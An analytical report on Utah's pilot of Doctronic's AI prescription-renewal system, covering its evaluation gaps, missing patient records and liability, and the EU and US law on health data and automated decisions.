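Physicians could notice some gaps in a patient's record, and did so in 9% of recommended renewals. A physician who reads that a patient takes a drug that affects the kidneys knows to ask for a kidney test, but she has no such prompt to ask about an ulcer that the patient didn't mention and the pharmacy history doesn't show.

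Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients who ask for ibuprofen have had a bleeding ulcer, and that two of them mention it. The system escalates those two and approves the other eight. The reviewing physician reads those eight conversations, finds nothing wrong and also approves the renewals, so all eight count as agreement. The agreement rate would be just as high if 80 patients had concealed or forgotten an ulcer instead of eight.

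The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI system as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is a sensible benchmark for judgements such as whether a slightly old blood test is recent enough. It can't reveal a missing fact, because two physicians who both lack it will also agree.

Incident reports are also unlikely to reveal the problem. If the woman with the sore knee is admitted to hospital with a bleeding stomach, the state will learn of the connection only if someone finds out that an AI system renewed her ibuprofen and reports it. Her own doctor may not know about the renewal. The absence of reported incidents after three months is therefore weak evidence about what the system would do alone, particularly because the pilot had few patients and physicians were approving every renewal.

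A better test would give physicians the patients' records from all their providers, without showing them the AI system's decisions, to estimate q, the chance that an unseen record holds a reason not to renew. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly argued in a letter of 25 June that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It asked for evaluations of whether the system misses clinically significant problems.

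Doctronic's earlier evidence has the same weakness. Its proposal to the state cites a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, which the patient can describe. Renewing a prescription for a long-term illness depends more on the patient's history over several years.

### Whether to require the full health record

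On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a memorandum on whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's health record before renewing a prescription. In it, the office concedes a good deal to the pilot's critics.

It lists what a dispensing history can't be relied on to contain:

- laboratory results, such as the kidney tests that matter for metformin, a diabetes drug
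- trends in blood pressure and heart rate, which may show that a treatment has become too strong
- diagnoses the patient may not volunteer, such as bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant, or a recent pregnancy
- allergic or other bad reactions, including one after a single dose
- notes from recent visits, which may show that a doctor stopped or changed a drug
- a clinician's own concerns, for instance that the patient isn't taking the tablets

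The Office then argues that ordinary care is often provided without this information too. Pharmacists in most states can supply more of a long-term medicine based on the dispensing history when they can't reach the prescriber. In Utah, a pharmacist may give an emergency refill of 30 days or the quantity last supplied. For years, telehealth doctors have renewed prescriptions for people they have never met, usually without the patients' earlier records. Even in a patient's regular clinic, a covering clinician may process a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. A strict rule would therefore hold Doctronic to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

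This is a fair challenge to anyone who compares the AI system with an ideal doctor, but the comparisons are inexact. An emergency refill covers a patient until someone can reach the prescriber, while Doctronic replaces the prescriber's decision, sometimes repeatedly. The clinician working through the queue can open the record if something looks odd. The Office admits that precise national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals are limited, so nobody can say whether Doctronic does better or worse than those clinicians. If existing services also miss important history, that may be a reason to improve them.

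The most important objection is in the memorandum itself. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may have known her for years, but Doctronic's text conversation provides neither an examination nor that familiarity. Doctronic also renews drugs for chronic illness, where the Office thinks missing history matters most. Whether a dose is still right depends on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed, and neither a single check of the pharmacy history nor a single conversation reliably captures those changes.

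### Three options and the softer choice

The Office considered three policies. Option A would let Doctronic renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment on her first or second visit to the service. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps, but would let it renew anyway if the patient declined, as long as it recorded why. Option C would leave the pilot as it was.

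The Office chose Option B, arguing that the list of permitted drugs already leaves out those for which a full record matters most, that patients would be about as well protected as they are in several ordinary services, and that the pilot's data would be worth the remaining risk.

It also raised the concern that Option A would shut out the people who need the service most. It cites a figure that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But those adults could still have used the service under Option A by accepting the free appointment, so the figure doesn't measure how many would lose access. Option A would exclude only people who had no retrievable record and refused to speak to a clinician. Some would have good reasons to refuse, such as a job with no private place to take a call. An appointment also can't recover old records, so it would protect a forgetful patient only if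 the clinician asked better questions than the software.

The Office's first reason is the most open to question. The Office says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list attached to the signed agreement has 192 entries, and many are low-risk, such as vitamins, allergy tablets and eye drops. But it also includes metformin, for which the memorandum says kidney tests are relevant, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test. It includes furosemide and spironolactone, two diuretics (drugs that make the body shed fluid) that can disturb potassium levels. The state removed some drugs on experts' advice before the launch, but the published counts have stayed at about 190, so the list can't have changed much.

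The Office also counts the physician review in phase one as a reason not to require records. That protection is temporary by design, so the case for requiring records gets stronger when phase one ends.

Recording why patients decline should help identify the obstacles to sharing records. Option B could also help estimate q, because Doctronic could check whether the records patients share change its decisions. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, but the result would still be more informative than another agreement rate. The memorandum contains no plan for this check.

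### Added rules for blood thinners, steroids and other drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had objected to several drugs on the list. In response, the Office proposed stricter rules for some of them in the same memorandum:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate after any "yes". Start with a 30-day supply, require a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician review twice a year after that, and release nothing without current laboratory results |
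| Short, tapering courses of steroids | Never renew them automatically |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

If the woman with the sore knee were still taking her blood thinner, the rules for drugs that affect clotting would help her. Her answers to the questions would show that she had started taking ibuprofen, and a physician would review the case.

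For these few drugs, the Office has in effect rejected its own softer option. A patient on apixaban can decline to share her whole record, but she can't get the drug without recent laboratory results. A clinic might write this kind of minimum-data requirement for itself, and it seems better than one rule for all 190 drugs. The choice of drugs is harder to understand. The proposal requires a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for furosemide. The new rules also omit ticagrelor, which is on the original list and, like apixaban, reduces clotting.

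The state's slides list several changes to the pilot that match the memorandum, including better record requirements, clearer procedures for certain drugs and the removal of one drug. The slides don't name the drug, but it is likely flecainide.

### Objections from the medical board and physicians

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, it asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and interactions. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

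The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that practising clinicians had vetted the plan, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that the board had not acted in a public meeting. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

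The board explained what a careful renewal involves but offered no evidence that ordinary renewals meet that standard. The state's reply addressed phase one, but the board's concern applies mainly to phases two and three.

The American College of Physicians took a more conditional position than the board. It opposes moving to renewals without prior physician approval until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair to different groups of patients. It also warned that physicians may come to trust the software too much. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supports suspension, expects this too and fears that review will become "rubber-stamp approval". It wants medical boards to require records of when clinicians override an AI system. Doctronic's physicians asked for more information in 9% of cases, which suggests that they weren't approving everything automatically,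 at least in the first months, but they may become less attentive as they review more renewals.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford University, wrote one of the main journal analyses of the pilot, in *JAMA Health Forum*. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she considers its safeguards meaningful. However, TechTarget notes her concern about "scope creep", in which a company expands or alters an approved tool and faces less scrutiny the second time. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once it has shown that the system is safe. Those drugs could help many people, but evidence from renewing allergy tablets would do little to show whether the system can handle them.

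### The harm from lapsed prescriptions

A patient who can't renew a medicine may stop taking it. The memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. It adds that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while software could answer within minutes. The American College of Physicians also accepts that wrongly interrupting treatment can cause serious harm.

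Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. People also stop taking medicines because they forget, can't afford them or dislike the side effects. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions, but he included cost in that share, and an AI renewal doesn't make the medicine cheaper.

The benefit also depends on who uses the service. A patient with a regular doctor and a week's tablets left gains some convenience. The service could help much more if a patient has just moved to a rural county and run out of a blood-pressure drug, but her records are also more likely to be scattered among clinics, where the system can't access them. For her, a short supply and a prompt appointment would probably be safer than a refusal or repeated 90-day renewals.

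Utah says on its page about the pilot that it has no robust evidence yet of how large the benefit is, because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases. Patients and pharmacists have mentioned round-the-clock service, help in several languages and, in some cases, a more thorough medical history than usual.

### Who answers for a mistake

The agreement does not limit patients' right to sue. Utah has promised only not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic, or against physicians named on renewals who have no direct contact with the patient.

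In its May memorandum, the Office objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied that any doctor-patient relationship existed and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the other two provisions not to apply to AI renewals. The state's slides list clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

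Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI system. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said the courts have not settled whether the company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. She also said that most of the drugs on the list carry little risk. Missing records would complicate a lawsuit. If a patient bled after a renewal, the company could argue that she had failed to mention an ulcer, and the patient's lawyer could reply that the company had chosen not to check with the hospital that treated the ulcer before deciding.

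### The pilot since the summer

The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and it allows one extension of up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's AI pilots on 9 October. The state had begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data by the summer, but neither the state nor the company appears to have published the results or announced a move to phase two.

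Meanwhile, Utah has expanded the wider programme. Another pilot, run by the company Legion, renews psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it has limits similar to Doctronic's and escalates cases immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. In October, the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The new projects include acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

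On 24 November, the Office posted draft legislation for 2027 that would set permanent rules for such systems. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific person before it reaches the patient. Phase one of the Doctronic pilot could meet that definition, but phases two and three could not, because any review would happen after the prescription had gone to the pharmacy.

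## What the law requires of health data and automated decisions

Utah's draft legislation defines a proper review of an AI decision but does not set a standard for the quality of the patient's record at the time of review. European law addresses data quality more directly, although most of the relevant duties are not yet in effect. Patients in Europe and the United States also have rights over what their records contain, and some of those rights let them make a record less complete.

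### Training data under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients is usually high-risk because it counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Systems that triage emergency patients are also high-risk, under a separate list of uses.

Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative. As far as possible, the data must also be free of errors and "complete in view of the intended purpose". The developer must document where the data came from, state what they are supposed to measure, and identify any gaps that prevent compliance. The data must also suit the setting where people will use the system.

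No health record is complete in the everyday sense, so Article 10's reference to purpose matters. A dataset for predicting kidney injury needs kidney tests but not eye tests. Even then, a hospital that tested only 200 of its 1,000 patients may have a complete record of the tests it performed but no results for the other 800 patients. A reasonable reading of Article 10 is that developers should list the facts a decision needs, measure how often each is missing and why, and test the system on data with the gaps that will occur in use.

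Reading the completeness requirement in Article 10 of the EU AI Act literally could do harm. To correct for missingness shift, where the pattern of missing data differs between training and use, developers must delete some of their training data. This makes the data less complete but better suited to the purpose. The wording of Article 10 seems to allow this, but no court has had reason to decide because the duty does not apply yet.

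The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which would include emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* counts medical devices among the regulated products, whose original deadline was August 2027. High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a model trained on poor records could stay in use for years.

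Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU delayed compliance so that companies would have technical standards first. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. For health data, the delay will have been worthwhile if the standards define "complete" in a way developers can test. The rules may change again, since the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 10 would not apply directly.

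### The hospital's duty over input data

Article 26, which the EU has postponed to the same dates, covers the data a system receives in use. It applies to the deployer, meaning the hospital or other organisation that uses the system. Deployers must ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Unlike Article 10, Article 26 does not mention errors or completeness.

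"Representative" is an odd standard for one patient's record. A hospital could reasonably take it to mean that the record should resemble those the developer used for testing, with similar gaps. The limit to data under the deployer's control is also open to dispute. A European renewal service that consulted only a pharmacy network could say it had no control over the network's data, but a regulator could answer that the service chose not to consult other sources.

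A patient who uses an app at home is not a deployer under the EU AI Act, because the definition excludes personal use. She therefore has no legal duty to check the records she downloads. That seems right, but often nobody else has a duty to check them either. The developer of a high-risk system must still make it as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, which should include the ordinary defects of downloaded records.

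The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A European clinic that stopped a patient's blood thinner by phone but left it marked "active" in the record for ten months would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement.

### A quality label for datasets

The European Health Data Space regulation, which the EU adopted in 2025, sets rules for sharing health records among clinics and for reusing them in research, including the training of AI. From March 2029, datasets that holders make available for reuse can carry a quality label, and those collected with public funding must have one. The label covers the source of the data, their completeness and accuracy, the population and period they describe, and any merging with other datasets. It also covers the average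 time a person appears in the data.

This would help a developer considering 20 years of hospital records in which the typical patient appears for only eight months. But the label only describes the data and sets no minimum. A dataset that lacks half of its kidney results can carry an accurate label, and the buyer has to judge whether the gap matters. An overall completeness score could also hide the difference between tests nobody ordered and results that got lost. The Commission has until March 2027 to settle the technical details and could improve the label considerably by requiring separate figures for unordered tests and lost results.

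The same regulation lets people opt out of having their records reused, without giving a reason. If people with psychiatric diagnoses opt out more often than others, models will have less data about them. The label's figures on population coverage might show a low number of patients, but probably not why the number is low.

### Adding, correcting and hiding entries

Patients' rights over their records differ between the EU and the United States, where the main health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA).

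| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Add an entry | From 2029, marked as the patient's own | No general right under HIPAA |
| Correct an error | Answer due within one month, or three in complex cases | Answer due within 60 days, or 90 with an extension |
| Hide an entry from clinicians | From 2029, without the provider's consent | Patients can ask, but providers can usually refuse |

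The European right to add entries would let the woman with the sore knee record her bleeding ulcer herself, and software would be able to distinguish her statement from a doctor's. She could not alter what a doctor had written, but could request a correction online. The GDPR already gives her a right to have incomplete data completed, for instance with a supplementary statement. If she disputes an entry, she can also demand that the clinic restrict the entry's use while it checks the facts, which could keep a false diagnosis away from automated software.

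These new rights will apply to patient summaries and prescriptions from March 2029, and to test results, scans and discharge reports from March 2031. Between those dates, a European app may be guaranteed a list of medicines but not the laboratory results needed to judge them, a situation similar to that of Utah's renewal system.

Under HIPAA, a provider may refuse to correct an entry if it considers the entry "accurate and complete", or if another organisation created it, unless that organisation is no longer available to act. A patient whose wrong diagnosis has spread from one hospital to three others may therefore have to go back to the first. After a refusal, she can submit a statement of disagreement, which the provider must include when it later discloses the disputed entry. An app that reads only coded entries could easily miss the statement.

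HIPAA generally does not apply to a chatbot that a patient has chosen for herself, so it gives her no right to correct her profile there. Patients' apps can usually only read hospital records. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from ONC, the federal health technology office, lists interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions" among its aims for future regulation. Such interfaces could let patients send corrections back to the clinic.

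### When a hidden entry is also a safety warning

The right to hide entries protects patients who would otherwise avoid care or conceal something from every doctor. It can also create a gap that nobody else can detect, because under the European regulation a provider cannot see that a patient has restricted access. The regulation requires that patients be warned that hiding data may affect their care, and it allows doctors to access restricted data when a patient's life is at stake.

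Suppose the woman with the sore knee was drinking heavily when the hospital treated her ulcer, and she hides the record of the whole stay because of the drinking. Her doctor's software finds no record of the drinking or the ulcer and may recommend ibuprofen. A coverage notice won't help if it lists the hospital as searched but doesn't say that she restricted the record.

Marking the gap would warn the doctor but weaken the patient's privacy, since a "restricted" label invites questions she wanted to avoid. A related feature in some American record systems tags a care summary as restricted and limits how the recipient may pass it on. Few vendors adopted it. According to a December 2025 proposal published on govinfo, 35 products were certified to send such tags and 36 to receive them, out of 707 active certifications. The proposal would remove both features from the certification programme.

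Software used by the patient herself may be a better solution. The European right lets her hide parts of her record from professionals while keeping her own access, so her copy could be more complete than her doctor's. An app on her phone could privately show her a warning that ibuprofen might be dangerous because of an ulcer she had hidden. When she chose what to hide, it could suggest keeping the ulcer visible and hiding the notes about alcohol. Clinics can help by asking every patient about past bleeding before prescribing drugs like ibuprofen, whatever the record contains.

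HIPAA does require a provider to keep a treatment from a patient's insurer if she asks and has paid for it in full. Her insurance claims will then lack the treatment, which is another reason not to use claims as a full check on the medical record.

### Decisions by software alone in European law

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing to renew a heart medicine would very probably count. The law makes exceptions, but a decision that uses health data generally requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The organisation must also have safeguards. When it relies on consent, these include the patient's right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

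A decision may still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a clinician signs it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A hospital whose doctors approve nearly every software recommendation could face the same argument, although the court has not applied the ruling to medicine. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract.

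The patient's right to give her point of view could be more effective than human review at catching an ulcer missing from her record, but only if she learns which facts the software used and can respond before taking the tablets.

### The FDA and software for patients

American federal law has no general equivalent of the European right. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead regulates some medical software as a device, and the Cures Act exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses the FDA's revised guidance on them, which dates from 6 January 2026. In brief, the software must:

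- not analyse medical images or signals
- work with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines
- support or advise a health professional
- let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Software that advises patients does not meet the third condition. The FDA's guidance concerns software for health professionals, and CITI Program, a compliance training provider, describes tools for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". But software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's disclaimer about its health feature is therefore a legal position as well as a warning to users. The FDA can consider other evidence of a company's intent, including its advertising.

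The distinction between doctors and patients makes sense in principle, because a doctor can recognise bad advice. It works less well when the record is faulty, because the patient may be more likely to notice the problem.

The 2026 guidance also relaxes the FDA's approach to software that offers only one recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will use "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That means the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software, even if they apply. One example is software that suggests a particular approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history.

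Information missing from a patient's record may affect whether only one option is appropriate. For example, ibuprofen can look like the obvious choice for a sore knee if the record omits the patient's ulcer. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended telling clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, and Cooley calls the 2026 changes incremental. Developers would do well to follow that advice whenever their software recommends a single option, since the doctor sees no alternative that might prompt doubts.

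### Disclosure of what a model learned from

Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these "source attributes" include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how the vendor validated it and what its known risks are. The definition of a predictive tool in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) is broad, covering technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions. But the requirement applies to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes. It would not normally cover a chatbot that a patient connects herself.

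ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. Its deregulatory rule, known as HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Vendors have about three weeks left under the old rule. HTI-5 also ends related duties, including the obligation to manage a tool's risks and keep the information about it up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). In total, it removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Ending the disclosures accounts for only part of the rule's projected saving of $1.55 billion.

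ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic accepts that clinicians rarely opened it but replies that the main readers were hospital committees deciding whether to buy or keep a tool. The FDA is only a partial substitute, because much decision-support software falls outside its device rules. Most public comments opposed the change.

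The critics have the better argument. A doctor on a night shift doesn't need to study how a sepsis model was trained, but somebody at the hospital should find out whether the training labels depended on doctors ordering antibiotics. The 31 attributes were not ideal, since they did not specifically require figures on missing values. But they did cover how relevant the training data were to the place where the tool would be used, which could have prompted a discussion of missingness shift.

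Hospitals can still demand the information by contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. They could improve on the old list by asking how often each input was missing in the training data, how the model handles a missing value, and whether the vendor tested it on records with more gaps. A large hospital group can insist on answers before it signs, but a small rural hospital may have less bargaining power and fewer staff to check them.

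A Medicare pilot of AI-assisted payment decisions shows why someone should check automated decisions. The AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, obtained through a lawsuit. The clinicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI did not. These were decisions about payment, and the percentages don't show how many of the AI's refusals were due to missing documents. The scale of the reversals is known only because the government kept records.

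### Liability and the Winters suit

Scott Winters's suit against OpenAI tests whether courts will treat a chatbot's advice as medical practice. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o told him his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure were not yet serious, and that it advised him to stay in his recliner and move little until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. He had a pulmonary embolism about two weeks later. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the complaint also alleges that the chatbot had diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure.

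Winters accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence and the "unauthorized practice of medicine", as MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026) reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the unauthorized-practice claim succeeds, a disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment may protect companies less than they expect. But because Winters had not connected any records, the case is unlikely to determine who is liable when a connected record is wrong.

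A case about an ulcer missing from the patient's record would be harder to prove. The patient would have to show that the chatbot should have asked about ulcers, that she would have answered correctly, and that she would then have avoided ibuprofen. The developer could blame the hospital for a missing entry, and the hospital could blame the developer because the app failed to import it. A log of which records the software searched and what it asked the patient would help a court decide between their accounts.

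A new European product liability directive will make it somewhat easier for injured people to prove their claims. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. The directive does not treat information itself as a product, so a false diagnosis in a record would probably not count as a defective product, but software that acted on it without reasonable checks might.

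Courts can also presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Article 10 of the AI Act could become such a rule for medical software trained on badly incomplete records. Because of the postponement, patients injured by AI in medical devices generally cannot rely on it before August 2028.
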